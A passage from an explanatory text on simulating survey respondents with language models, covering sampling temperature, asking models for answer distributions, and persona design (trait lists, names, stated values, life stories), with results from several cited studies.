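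These figures are optimistic, partly because the tuning chose the settings that came closest to the human data, and the reported reductions in distance were measured against the same data. Some of the improvement therefore comes from chance differences among the many settings tried. The best temperature also varied by experiment. The model caught up with Qwen-72B at 3.0 in a study of pricing contracts, but needed 3.5 or 4.0 in one on auction reserve prices. Someone simulating a new experiment would have no human data to use in choosing the temperature.

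The other problem is failed replies. The share of runs that gave usable numbers often dropped sharply above a temperature of 1.5. Zhang and colleagues allowed three attempts per question and left out any simulated participant that failed all three, so the results at high temperatures describe only the runs that stayed coherent, which probably gave less unusual replies. In one inventory experiment, no combination of settings at 3.5 or 4.0 completed all three of its repeat runs.

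The benefit did not extend to every model and prompt either. At high temperatures, Llama-70B tended to produce extreme numbers when it was not asked to reason first. This made its Wasserstein distance from the human data very large, because that measure grows with how far off each answer is.

### Cases where changing the temperature hurt

A metric that depends on who gives which answer can change in the opposite direction. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave three models a respondent's real answers to one psychological questionnaire, then had them fill in a different questionnaire as that person. Across 40 respondents, they computed the correlation between the real score on the first questionnaire and the simulated score on the second, and compared it with the correlation in a panel of 2,058 people. The table gives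 the average absolute error over six pairs of questionnaires.

| Model | Default temperature | Error at default | Default + 0.2 | Default + 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 0.406 | 0.461 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 0.254 | 0.334 | 0.363 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.8 | 0.228 | 0.275 | 0.314 |

The error rose with every increase in temperature in all three models, probably because the added noise weakened the simulated correlations. The samples are small, and even among real people the correlations in samples of 40 matched those of the full panel only loosely (r = 0.81), so a single rise of 0.05 in the error would mean little. The agreement between the three models is stronger evidence. Lee and Wang tried no temperature below the defaults, so lower ones might have done better than the defaults. The result probably does not carry over to simulations whose correlations start out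 too strong, since noise can move those closer to the human values.

Lee and Wang also tested Llama on a six-question scale with no persona. It put 60 percent of its answers on the midpoint and never used the second or fourth option. The entropy was 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for real people. No temperature they tried improved this nearly as much as giving the model one respondent's answers to another questionnaire, which raised the entropy to 2.01 bits. Because some of the persona-free answers were at the two ends of the scale, their variance looked normal throughout, and a check of the SD ratio would not have detected the problem.

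Changing the temperature can also make the average answer less accurate, and the average is the one thing that simulations tend to get right. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, simulated the World Values Survey in ten countries, using personas built from respondents' stated values. They point out that on an ordered scale a higher temperature pulls the average toward the middle, while a lower one concentrates the answers on the most likely option, and either can make the predicted average worse. For example, if a model gives the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 1, 2, 7, 80 and 10 percent, the average is 3.96 and the standard deviation is 0.58. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the standard deviation to 1.05 but lowers the average to 3.69. Lowering the temperature doesn't reliably protect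 the average either, and it reduces the spread even further.

### Reconciling the results

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how many tokens the temperature acts on. In the Pew questions it acts on one digit, and GPT-4o assigned almost all the probability to a single answer. In the operations experiments, the model could write up to 300 words around its number, and most experiments ran for many rounds, with earlier decisions fed back into the prompt. A small change in an early sentence or order can alter everything after it, so the final numbers vary more than they would if the temperature acted on a single token. The studies also tested different temperature ranges. Jang and colleagues stopped at 1.5, about where the operations simulations began to break down, though some of their best settings were well above that.

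The rest comes from the choice of metric. In a collapsed simulation, nearly any moderate extra spread improves TV and the Wasserstein distance, as the coin flips did. Extra spread lowers the correlations that Lee and Wang used when it is unrelated to the respondent, and it raises the average error that Abels and colleagues used when the distribution is lopsided. All of these results could hold for one model on one survey. None of the studies shows that temperature restores stable differences between people with the same persona, and the formula gives no reason to expect it, since every call with the same prompt draws from the same flattened distribution.

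### Fitting the temperature to human answers afterwards

A different procedure goes by the same name. The researcher reads the probabilities of the answer options from the model once, then looks for the T that brings them closest to known human distributions, without collecting new answers. The adjustment happens after the model has run, so the text can't become incoherent and the interface's limit on T doesn't matter. The procedure requires access to the token probabilities and some human data.

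Meister and colleagues applied this to the answer probabilities in their benchmark. GPT-4's mean TV fell from 0.550, much worse than uniform guessing (0.363), to 0.273, clearly better. The model evidently ranked many of the answers sensibly but was far too confident. Llama-3-70B's mean TV fell only from 0.495 to 0.469, still worse than guessing. An extremely high temperature would have turned Llama's answers into uniform guesses and scored about 0.363, so the fitted value apparently wasn't the one that minimised TV on these questions, and the result may understate what fitting can do for Llama.

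Abels and colleagues add a correction that keeps the average in place. They replace each probability pₖ with

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) · exp(β rₖ)

where rₖ is the number of the answer on the scale. The first factor is the ordinary temperature adjustment. The second tilts the distribution toward one end of the scale, and a simple numerical search finds the β that returns the average to its original value. In the example above, with T = 2, a β of about 0.29 restores the average to 3.96 and leaves a standard deviation of 0.90, so most of the added spread survives.

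They chose T for each question by fitting it on human answers to all the other questions, which is a fair test of how the method would do on a new question in a population that has already answered similar ones. The variance of the corrected distributions came much closer to that of real respondents. The correction cannot fix an average that was already wrong. It also widens each persona's answer distribution separately, so individual answers drawn from q have more within-person noise, which matters when simulated respondents have to answer consistently.

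### Which models allow it

Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can set any temperature, which is how the operations study reached 4.0. Commercial interfaces are more restrictive. Anthropic's has long capped the temperature at 1, which is also the default, so users of Claude could not raise it to get more varied answers. OpenAI's reasoning models, from o1 in 2024 to the original GPT-5 in 2025, rejected any value other than the default. These limits change between releases and can depend on whether the model's reasoning mode is on, so a test request is useful before planning a sweep of temperatures.

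Default temperatures differ (Lee and Wang's table lists 0.8 and 1.0), so a study that reports "default temperature" without the number is hard to repeat. A temperature sweep should include the share of invalid replies at each setting and count them against that setting. When Zhang and colleagues automated their search for good settings, they assigned the worst distance seen so far to any combination that failed to finish. This kept the search away from temperatures that looked good only because the bad replies had dropped out.

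## Asking the model for the whole distribution of answers

Temperature can only reweight the probabilities a model already gives to the answers. A researcher can instead ask the model to state what share of a group would choose each answer, and use this described distribution in place of pooled single answers. It takes one call per question and group instead of hundreds, and on most of the surveys researchers have tried, it comes much closer to the real answers. But it contains only shares, so it doesn't provide simulated respondents.

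### Three ways to get a distribution

A researcher who wants to know how the renters in the earlier example would answer the question about apartment buildings can read the model's probabilities for the answers 1 to 5 directly. These show the same collapse as pooled single answers, but without the sampling noise. When Meister and colleagues ran their tests, however, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic's returned none.

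Another option is to ask for, say, 30 answers from 30 different renters in one reply, and tally them. Unlike with separate calls, the earlier answers are in the model's context, so it can balance later ones against them.

The simplest option is to ask for percentages. A request might read:

> A survey asked adult renters in this town whether the town should allow more apartment buildings. The possible answers were 1 (strongly oppose), 2 (oppose), 3 (neither), 4 (support) and 5 (strongly support). Estimate the percentage of renters who chose each answer. Reply only with a JSON object with keys "1" to "5" and values that add up to 100.

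JSON is a text format for labelled values that software can read. If the reply gives 8, 14, 22, 34 and 22 percent, the researcher continues as follows:

1. Check that every option has a number, that none is negative, and that the total is 100. Rescale the numbers if the total is slightly off. Repeat the request if an option is missing, and record how often this happens.
2. If the aim is only to estimate the shares, stop here and use the percentages.
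3. If the analysis needs individual records, draw them with ordinary software. The running totals are 8, 22, 44, 78 and 100. Each record gets a random number between 0 and 100, and the running totals turn it into an answer. For example, 51.3 lies between 44 and 78, so the answer is 4.
4. Repeat this for the other groups, and weight each group by its share of the population.

If the researcher draws 100 records at random from these shares, the results will typically differ from the shares by a total variation distance of about 0.08. The researcher can avoid this error by assigning answer 1 to exactly 8 records, answer 2 to 14, and so on, then shuffling the records.

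The random numbers have to come from outside the model. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78 percent of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52 percent of calls.

Smaller or older models may not follow the format. In tests by Meister and colleagues, Llama-2-70B gave usable percentages 97 percent of the time but usable lists only 3 percent of the time, and Llama-3-8B gave usable answers in either format less than half the time. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) avoided this with software that lets a model produce only valid JSON with the right options.

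### How the formats compare

Meister and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison of these formats. They asked five models from 2023 and 2024 to reproduce the answers of real groups in three datasets:

- 100 contentious questions from Pew surveys, with separate answers for Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and White Americans.
- 100 questions from two international surveys, on which countries disagreed strongly.
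- A new survey in which 346 people read short summaries of books and rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they were to read each one. Its purpose was to test matters of taste, which have a less direct connection with politics and culture.

Each prompt named the group, and half of the prompts also contained real answer distributions for similar questions. Averaged across all prompts, GPT-4's total variation distance from the human answers was 0.229 when it wrote percentages and 0.278 when it wrote a list of 30 answers, compared with 0.550 for its raw probabilities and 0.363 for uniform guessing. In all five models, the error was 9 to 44 percent higher for lists than for percentages.

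Half of the prompts included real distributions, so these averages are somewhat better than a researcher without such data would get. The table shows GPT-4's TV with prompts that only named the group.

| Format | US opinion | International opinion | Interest in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 0.181 | 0.319 | 0.248 |
| List of 30 answers | 0.238 | 0.378 | 0.264 |
| Raw probabilities | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.682 |
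| Uniform guessing | 0.381 | 0.486 | 0.223 |

On questions about US opinion, GPT-4's percentages had less than half the error of uniform guessing. On questions about interest in books, all five models, including GPT-4, had more error than uniform guessing. Naming the group in the prompt cut GPT-4's error on US opinion from 0.400 to 0.181, but it didn't help on the book questions, where the error was 0.230 with no group named.

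The book result is harder to judge because the data are noisy. Only about 18 people per group rated each book, so even a perfect estimate of a group's true shares would have scored roughly 0.15, only a little better than uniform guessing. Still, the models did no better than uniform guessing, and product research often asks about tastes of this kind.

### How well people guess the answers

Meister and colleagues also paid several hundred online workers to estimate the distributions for the US opinion and book questions. The workers' TV was 0.250. When the models answered in percentages, GPT-4 scored 0.204, three other models scored between 0.219 and 0.235, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.259. The best models were therefore somewhat more accurate than the workers.

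Guessing better than online workers is a low standard. People are known to misjudge the opinions of the other political party, and few researchers would replace a survey with workers' guesses. The workers were not significantly better at estimating the answers of their own group than those of other groups. A distribution described by a model is probably best treated as an informed guess. It can help with choosing questions or planning a sample, but it is weak evidence about what a group thinks. Newer models may have a larger lead over human guessers.

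### Why single answers fail where descriptions succeed

Jang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could produce a distribution when the task required no information about people. They gave it the same kind of stated targets that they used to compare base and tuned models, and tried ten prompts on each of five targets, which ranged from a fair coin to an uneven split over five options. Eight of the prompts asked for one outcome per call. One of these was a plain request, and others added a report of how skewed the model's earlier answers had been, a warning about the bias, 20 examples in the right proportions, or an instruction to reason step by step. The average TV from the target for these eight prompts ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. Of the other two prompts, one asked for a list of 20 outcomes, and the other asked for the percentages, which outside software then used to draw outcomes. Both had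 an average TV of 0.03.

One of the failed prompts had the model itself carry out the drawing procedure described above by working out the running totals, picking a random number between 0 and 1, and returning the matching option. On the 70/30 target, every number it picked lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always returned the option with the 70 percent share. On two of the five-option targets, its answer usually didn't match the number it had picked.

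The success of the descriptive prompts here is not very impressive, because the prompt already contains the target and the model can nearly copy it. The experiment mainly shows that rewording a request for single answers doesn't fix those answers. It doesn't test whether a model can estimate the opinions of real people, which would require survey data.

Jang and colleagues also varied the length of the list. The table gives the TV from the target over 40 lists of each length.

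| Entries in list | Even split over five | Fair coin | 70/30 | 50/20/10/10/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

A list with one entry is a single answer and fails in the same way. Two entries already help a lot. The uneven five-option target needs ten entries because a list of five can't give any option a 10 percent share. A list should therefore have several times as many entries as the minimum needed to show the smallest share of interest. That minimum is 20 for an answer that 5 percent of people give.

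The entries are not independent draws. The model put the outcomes in almost the same order in separate lists of 20, and for the fair coin it tended to alternate heads and tails. Ten lists for the even split matched the target exactly when pooled, whereas 200 random draws would typically be off by about 0.06. This helps when estimating shares, but it means the usual formulas for sampling error don't apply. A researcher who turns lists into records should also shuffle each list separately. Otherwise, if the first respondent gets the first entry of every list, the second gets the second, and so on, the model's ordering may create spurious correlations between questions.

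Newer models behave similarly. Jang and colleagues repeated the test with five other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. No list had a TV above 0.05, but answers requested one at a time had a TV above 0.20 for 21 of the 25 combinations of model and target.

### Results on survey questions

On the 100 Pew questions from the earlier experiment, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o once per question for the share of the whole population choosing each answer, with no personas. The average TV was 0.22, less than half the 0.46 of the pooled personas. Matching the personas to the real respondents had not closed that gap. But the comparison changes two things at once, because in the descriptive prompt they asked for percentages instead of an answer, and about the public instead of a described person.

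Jang and colleagues tested whether descriptions are more accurate than single answers only where the model has good information about public opinion. They picked out the 25 questions that the model described worst, and even there the described distributions had less error (0.339) than the pooled answers (0.494). This is strong evidence, because choosing questions by one method's errors puts that method at a disadvantage. Across all 100 questions, the errors of the two methods were almost unrelated.

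The advantage also held for three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their TV was between 0.44 and 0.53 with pooled personas and between 0.24 and 0.29 with descriptions. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, gave a usable distribution for only 82 of the 100 questions, so its average excludes the other 18. The gap was smaller on 24 other questions with two to four options, where TV was 0.25 to 0.36 with personas and 0.18 to 0.20 with descriptions.

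Simulations with better models still need a remedy because their answers vary too little. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on data from economic games and a personality questionnaire, pooling predictions for individual people to build the simulated distributions. Six leading general-purpose models produced only 53 to 70 percent of the human standard deviation. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, came closest to the human averages but had the smallest spread of the six.

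Some of this shortfall is expected even when predictions are good. If a person's known traits explain only part of their behaviour, the best single guess for each person leaves out the unexplained part, so the guesses vary less than the people do. A model can therefore get better at predicting individuals without getting better at reproducing a population. In the ranking by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth on individual predictions and eleventh on distributions.

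The alternative is to change the model's weights. Huang and colleagues trained two models on human behaviour and improved their distributional results by 46 and 63 percent. Jang and colleagues propose training models to sample from the distributions they are told to follow, but haven't tested this.

### Asking for percentages persona by persona

A researcher can also combine percentages with personas. The prompt describes one person and asks how likely that person is to give each answer. Averaging these probabilities over all personas gives the group's distribution.

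Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways to get answers from a model, including asking for the whole distribution as percentages, using 32 million simulated responses. The other methods included reading token probabilities in three ways, forcing a choice between the options, and letting the model write freely and then classifying its text. The researchers ran eight open-weight models, two of them both with and without a reasoning mode. They simulated votes in the 2016 US election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections, and answers to seven Pew questions on social change.

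Percentages fitted subgroups better than forced single choices in the three election surveys, but not on the Pew questions. For Llama 8B, the reference model in their analysis, the errors were:

| Survey | Measure | Single choice | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| US election, 2016 | TV | 0.368 | 0.320 |
| German election, 2017 | TV | 0.331 | 0.223 |
| German election, 2025 | TV | 0.235 | 0.223 |
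| Pew questions on social change | Wasserstein distance | 0.070 | 0.075 |

These gains are much smaller than the ones Jang and colleagues found, which suggests that part of their improvement came from asking about the population directly. The gains may also be smaller because vote choice depends heavily on party. Personas with different stated parties already give different answers, so there is less lost variation to restore.

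Memorization may also explain part of the gain from asking for percentages. The models' training data probably included published results of the 2016 and 2017 surveys, but Ahnert and colleagues consider this unlikely for the 2025 survey, where the gain was the smallest of the three. A single comparison between two German elections can't establish the cause, but it is a reason to test the method on a survey newer than the model.

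Reasoning before answering didn't consistently improve the fit, but the layout of the options mattered. Ahnert and colleagues presented the options in original and reversed order, with and without letters, and measured how well the answers for each persona agreed across layouts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the largest models, agreement was 0.60 with percentages and 0.74 with single choices. Averaging the percentages from several option orders is therefore worthwhile.

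### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling, which Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a similar request, but its purpose is to make a tuned model's output more varied. The user asks the model to write several possible replies and give the probability of each. To get population shares, a researcher instead supplies the answers and asks the model how many people hold each view.

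The difference is largest for open questions. If the model lists five possible answers to "What is the most important problem facing the country?", their probabilities don't cover the answers it left out and may not match how common the listed views are among people. For a closed question about a named population, the two requests are nearly the same. On the 100 Pew questions, Jang and colleagues got an average TV of 0.23 with verbalized sampling and 0.22 with their own descriptive prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

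### What a described distribution leaves out

A distribution of answers for a whole group doesn't show which members give which answer. Respondents simulated by drawing from it don't differ in any stable or meaningful way, as in the coin-flip example. Asking for percentages for each persona keeps answers tied to the traits in the prompt, but two people with the same persona still differ only by chance.

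Asking for the distribution of answers to each question separately also loses the relationship between answers. Suppose 60 percent of renters support more apartment buildings, 60 percent support a new bus line, and 50 percent support both. Even if the model states both 60 percent shares correctly, a researcher who draws the two answers independently will get only about 36 percent of simulated renters supporting both. The researcher could ask for the share of renters who give each combination of answers, but this quickly becomes impractical because ten questions with five options each have almost ten million combinations.

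Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that the stated shares can also be too even. This fault can be hard to see in TV, which penalises too much spread far less than a collapse, so it helps to check the SD ratio and the score of uniform guessing as well.

A model will give plausible percentages for a small town or a new product as readily as for American voters, so its reply doesn't show whether the numbers for an unfamiliar population are accurate. Jang and colleagues point out that researchers can't verify the accuracy in advance without real answers. The best available check is still to test the model on similar questions that the same population has answered, preferably unpublished ones. Good results on national political surveys are weak evidence of accuracy on other topics, given how badly the models did on interest in books.

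Stereotypes can also survive, because asking for percentages changes how the model reports what it has learned about a group, but not what it has learned. In the book survey, the models that Meister and colleagues prompted to answer as Democrats put the share of "very likely to read" answers at 25 percent on average, when the real share was 12 percent. Such errors may cancel out in estimates for the whole population if they point in opposite directions for different groups, so a researcher who needs subgroup results has to check each subgroup separately.

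## Writing richer personas

Temperature and described distributions do not change the persona, so two simulated respondents with the same persona can differ only by chance. Writing a different persona for each respondent removes that limit. If every simulated renter has their own age, name, opinion about tradition or childhood in a particular town, even a model that always answers the same prompt the same way can produce a different, repeatable answer for each renter.

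Adding details to personas may create the wrong differences, though. Suppose age explains 3 percent of the variance in real people's answers to a question, but 40 percent in the simulation once ages are added to the prompts. The total spread of answers has grown, but simulated 30-year-olds agree with one another as much as before, and the simulation now also stereotypes people by age.

### Labels and lists of traits

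The shortest persona is a label, such as "a Hispanic woman". Researchers use it to get a model to express a group's views, but much of what the model has learned about the group may come from outsiders. Wang and colleagues collected answers from group members and from outsiders imitating them. In 18 of 24 comparisons (four models, six measures), models describing life as a person with impaired vision gave replies significantly closer to the imitations than to what people with impaired vision wrote. When asked about immigration in that role, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the faces of people at the border.

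Most simulations list several traits instead, which at least distinguishes a young conservative from an old one. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tests how models use such lists. The researchers gave four models the profiles of real survey respondents. Each profile had seven traits, including political views and party, for 10 questions from the US General Social Survey, and five traits, including country, for 16 questions from the World Values Survey. The models answered for about 100 respondents per question. One prompt asked for a single answer, and another asked for the probability of each option. The researchers compared how much of the variance in answers each trait explained in the simulation and among real people.

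One question was whether it is better for men to achieve outside the home while women look after the family. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variance in real Americans' answers and 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the shares were about 1.5 percent for real Americans and up to 67 percent for the models. These are extreme cases, but the table shows the median excess across all question-trait pairs, in percentage points of variance.

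| Model | US survey, single answer | US survey, probabilities | World survey, single answer | World survey, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.1 | 3.1 | 13.6 | 5.4 |

Sample size may account for some of these smaller excesses, because splitting 100 simulated respondents into seven political categories explains about 6 percent of the variance by chance alone. But chance can't plausibly explain a share of 60 percent.

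Asking for probabilities made the overall distributions much more accurate. On the US survey, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. But it did not reliably reduce the excess in the table, so a simulation can match the population well and still exaggerate the differences between its groups. A larger model doesn't solve this either, since Sonnet's excess was higher than Haiku's in every column.

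These errors would mislead anyone using a simulation to choose which group to focus on. With single answers, Sonnet misidentified the group with the most extreme view for half of the pairs on the US survey and 72 percent on the world survey. On whether people should provide for themselves, real answers differed by less than 5 points between education levels, while simulated answers differed by 74.

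On other measures, a list of traits seems to make hardly any difference. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) asked two models 31 World Values Survey questions, with and without eight traits of a real American respondent, for over 70,000 respondent-question pairs. Adding the traits raised the share of exact matches with the real person's answer from 39.1 to 39.8 percent for Qwen3-4B and lowered it from 37.0 to 36.6 percent for Llama-2-13B. Neither change was statistically significant. Random guessing would give 27.3 percent.

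This result is weak evidence about spread. Without traits, every respondent's prompt for a question was the same, so the simulated people could differ only through random sampling. Exact matches were still about as frequent as with traits, so they evidently don't show whether a simulation has any real variety. Both models are also small, and one dates from 2023. The largest changes occurred in small subgroups, one of which had only four farm owners, so chance may explain many of them.

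### When the list grows to 26 traits

If seven or eight traits are too few, the natural fix is to add more. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,144 personas with 26 traits each, covering demographics, psychology and personal details. Ten models used these personas to complete a 44-item personality questionnaire, judge 131 moral dilemmas and introduce themselves. The researchers compared the personality answers with those of 2,058 real people.

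The simulated answers gathered in a few clusters instead of spreading continuously as the real ones did. The models failed in different ways. One chose the midpoint of the scale for 83.7 percent of its answers. Qwen3-4B covered 80 percent of the regions where human answers lie, but its answers varied in only about 7 independent directions, compared with 14 for people. A third model's answers varied in more independent directions than people's did but covered only 6 percent of the human regions. Any single measure of variety would have missed at least one of these faults.

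Following the persona closely made the exaggeration worse. In every model whose answers ranked the personas almost perfectly on their assigned traits (a correlation above 0.9), personas at opposite ends of a personality trait were more than six within-group standard deviations apart. The top and bottom thirds of a normally distributed trait are only about four apart. A model can easily keep the extraverts above the introverts by making both extreme, so a check that each persona "stays in character" favors exaggerated personas.

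Part of the mismatch may come from the personas, because Xiao and colleagues sampled combinations of traits instead of copying them from the 2,058 people. They also found that no model mentioned social class in more than 43 percent of its self-introductions. That alone is not much of a problem, since real people often leave class out too. But if a trait affects neither the self-introductions nor the answers to closed questions, including it makes the prompt longer without adding variety.

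### Names and interview formats

A name can signal gender and ethnicity without stating either. Group labels appear mostly in text about a group, and the hope is that the model will instead associate names with text written by its members. Wang and colleagues tried two names each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. For Black men and women, the replies were often closer to what members of the group wrote when the prompt used names instead of labels. The benefit was less clear for White men and women. These comparisons concern whose views the model expresses, so they don't show that names make its replies more varied.

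The interview format presents the same traits through a short conversation. An interviewer asks for the person's gender and other traits one at a time, and the person states each before the survey question is asked. Unlike a persona built from a real interview, this format adds no new information about the person. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared it with a direct instruction ("You are…") and a third-person one ("Think of…"). They combined each format with three ways of conveying race and gender: a title and surname, a plain description, or labelled categories as in a database.

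Five open-weight models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 groups. In all five, names and the interview format reduced the number of words that set a group apart, such as "resilience" for Black personas or "heritage" for Hispanic ones. When the English prompt told one model to think of someone described by a plain label, such as "a Hispanic woman," 98.8 percent of the self-descriptions were not in English. With a title and surname in the same format, the share was 0.0 percent.

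Names and interviews also made the replies within each group more varied in meaning in most models, but not consistently in Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Lutz and colleagues used ten names per group with ten replies each, but generated all 100 replies for a description from the same prompt. Some of the extra variety with names may therefore come from using ten different prompts. The researchers also had no human self-descriptions for comparison, so more variety isn't necessarily more realistic.

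In the survey results, the interview format helped but names did not. On 100 Pew questions, OLMo-2-7B had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.14 from the real answers with a plain description or labelled categories, and 0.12 when the same traits were presented as an interview. With names, the distance was 0.14 in all three formats. OLMo-2-7B was the best of the five models. Random answers scored 0.25, and Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worse than that. Llama-3.3-70B gave a single option a probability above 99.9 percent in 88 percent of cases, so changing the wording of a persona could improve its answers very little.

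Names can also carry unintended information. Some models treated surnames common among Black Americans as French, and one wrote about a history enthusiast from Paris. Researchers who use names should use many per group and read a sample of free-text replies to see what the model infers from the names.

Changing a persona's format can also alter answers without improving them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* rewrote a list of traits as a sentence, which changed about 9 percent of the two Claude models' answers to the US survey. Running the original prompt again changed 1.1 percent of Sonnet's answers and 2.6 percent of Haiku's.

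### Stated values

Values are closer to opinions than age or income is, and they vary among people with the same demographic traits. Abels and colleagues build personas from ten World Values Survey items that political scientists use to map cultural differences. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw real respondents from the target country and take their answers to the ten items.
2. Have a language model turn each possible answer into one sentence beginning with "You".
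3. Combine the ten sentences for each respondent into a persona.
4. Ask a new survey question, read the probabilities of the answers, and average them over the personas.

A sentence saying only that someone opposes homosexuality may lead the simulating model to treat that person as conservative on everything. Abels and colleagues therefore asked the model that wrote the sentences to prevent such inferences. An invented example is "You think homosexuality is wrong, but this tells people little about your other political views." Sentences without this hedging gave less accurate averages. Two different hedging instructions worked about equally well, as did two different models for writing the sentences.

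Value personas predicted average answers better than country labels or demographic personas for most combinations of 12 models and ten countries. The largest gains were in countries that training data usually covers poorly, such as Ghana. But adding the item on postmaterialist values, which concerns priorities such as free speech over economic security, made the predicted averages more accurate for Japan and Sweden and less accurate for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

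The gain in spread was smaller. Value personas produced more variance than country labels, but still much less than real respondents showed, in every model family. The temperature correction that keeps the average fixed narrowed this gap, but did so by adding within-person noise.

*Answering the persona, not the person* shows how variance is divided when a persona contains many stated values. Each persona had 31 traits copied from one of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey: the person's country, nine facts about their life, and their answers to 21 questions about values. The table breaks down the variance of the answers to 15 other questions, scaled so that the total among real people is 1.

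| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained by the persona | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

In Gemini's answers, the personas explain more than three times as much variance as they should, and less than a third of the remaining human variation survives. A researcher who compared only overall standard deviations would miss this, because their ratio is 0.93, and might conclude that rich personas had nearly solved the problem. On whether obedience is the most important thing for children to learn, the personas alone produced more variance in both models' answers than real people's answers had in total.

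The models' answers depended most on the value closest in meaning to the question. The importance of equal treatment accounted for 67 percent of what the persona explained in GPT-5-mini's answers about reducing income differences, and 48 percent in Gemini's. Among real people it accounted for 14 percent, and country mattered more. In effect, the models treat caring about equality as support for redistribution, though many real people who care about equality don't want redistribution.

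This also limited how well the personas predicted individuals' answers. The simulated answers correlated with the matching person's answers at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A statistical estimate from the same 31 traits, fitted to human answers, reached 0.44, so the extra information was useful but the models used it badly.

Removing the dominant traits from personas stops the model from stereotyping by those traits, but it doesn't restore the missing differences between individuals. When the researchers withheld the three most influential traits for each question, GPT-5-mini's personas explained about half as much variance as before. The answers also became more concentrated, and the model relied more on a few of the remaining traits.

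### Life stories

Personal details can add variety without naming a demographic group. Wang and colleagues asked four models to react to imaginary situations, such as an app for renting other people's personalities, and measured how varied the replies were. They compared demographic labels with political leaning, personality types, star signs, and short personas written by crowdworkers, with details such as having a cat named George. The crowdworkers' personas tended to produce the most varied replies in three of the models, but the replies often repeated details from the persona, which inflated one of the measures. Star signs and personality types did well in the fourth model.

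A wide range of responses is useful for finding possible objections to a product when it doesn't matter how common each one is. It isn't evidence of realism, since adding star signs to personas can also widen the range.

For a simulated population, a life story has to fit a real kind of person. The obvious method, giving a tuned model a list of traits and asking for a biography, lets the model fill every gap with details it treats as typical of those traits. Taday Morocho and colleagues cite research on US elections in which simulated populations drifted further from real outcomes as a model generated more of the personas' details.

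Anthology, which Suhong Moon, Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues introduced in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024), reverses the order. It first collects life stories and then works out whom they could describe:

1. Give a base model an open request such as "Tell me about yourself" and let it continue in the first person. Repeat this to collect thousands of stories. Because the request names no traits, the stories don't have to illustrate any.
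2. After each story, ask the model the narrator's age, sex, income and so on, many times. The shares of the answers give a probability for each trait.
3. Compare each story with each real respondent in the target survey by multiplying the probabilities of that respondent's traits. If a story's narrator is a woman with probability 0.9 and has a low income with probability 0.6, its score for a low-income woman is 0.54.
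4. Match stories to respondents. One option is to use each story at most once and maximise the total score. The other gives each respondent the best story, even if several people share it.
5. Put the matched story and the respondent's traits before the survey questions.

The choice in step 4 affects spread. Letting respondents share stories gives a better demographic fit, but respondents with the same story and traits are then the same simulated person. Using each story only once keeps everyone different, but some respondents get a story that fits them poorly. A larger collection of stories eases both problems.

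Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues tested Anthology on three Pew surveys with two open-weight models. They report answer distributions up to 18 percent closer to the human ones than other ways of writing personas produced, and improvements of up to 27 percent on measures of consistency. One of these measures compares the correlations between questions with those among real people, which is a harder test than matching the spread of answers. Both figures are best-case improvements over other simulations and don't show how close the results came to the human floor.

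A matched story is still a guess about the respondent. The match uses only demographic traits, so the childhood, job and family in the story don't describe anyone in the survey. If these details influence the model's answers as they influence real people's opinions, the simulated population can have realistic variety even though no individual is right. If they don't, the story adds random variation, like coin flips saved for each respondent. Even with a long story, the model may give a different answer on the next call.

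### Testing one layer at a time

A finished persona gives no indication of which part of the text produced the spread. The safest approach is to build it up in layers and test each one on respondents whose real answers are available:

1. Keep the respondents, questions, model and temperature fixed. Start with no persona, then add the demographic traits, then the interview format or names, then values, and finally a life story.
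2. Run every version several times per respondent and question.
3. Compute the variance between respondents inside each group, along with the share of variance explained by group and the error in the average.
4. Predict the real and the simulated answers from the same traits, and look for any trait that matters far more in the simulation.
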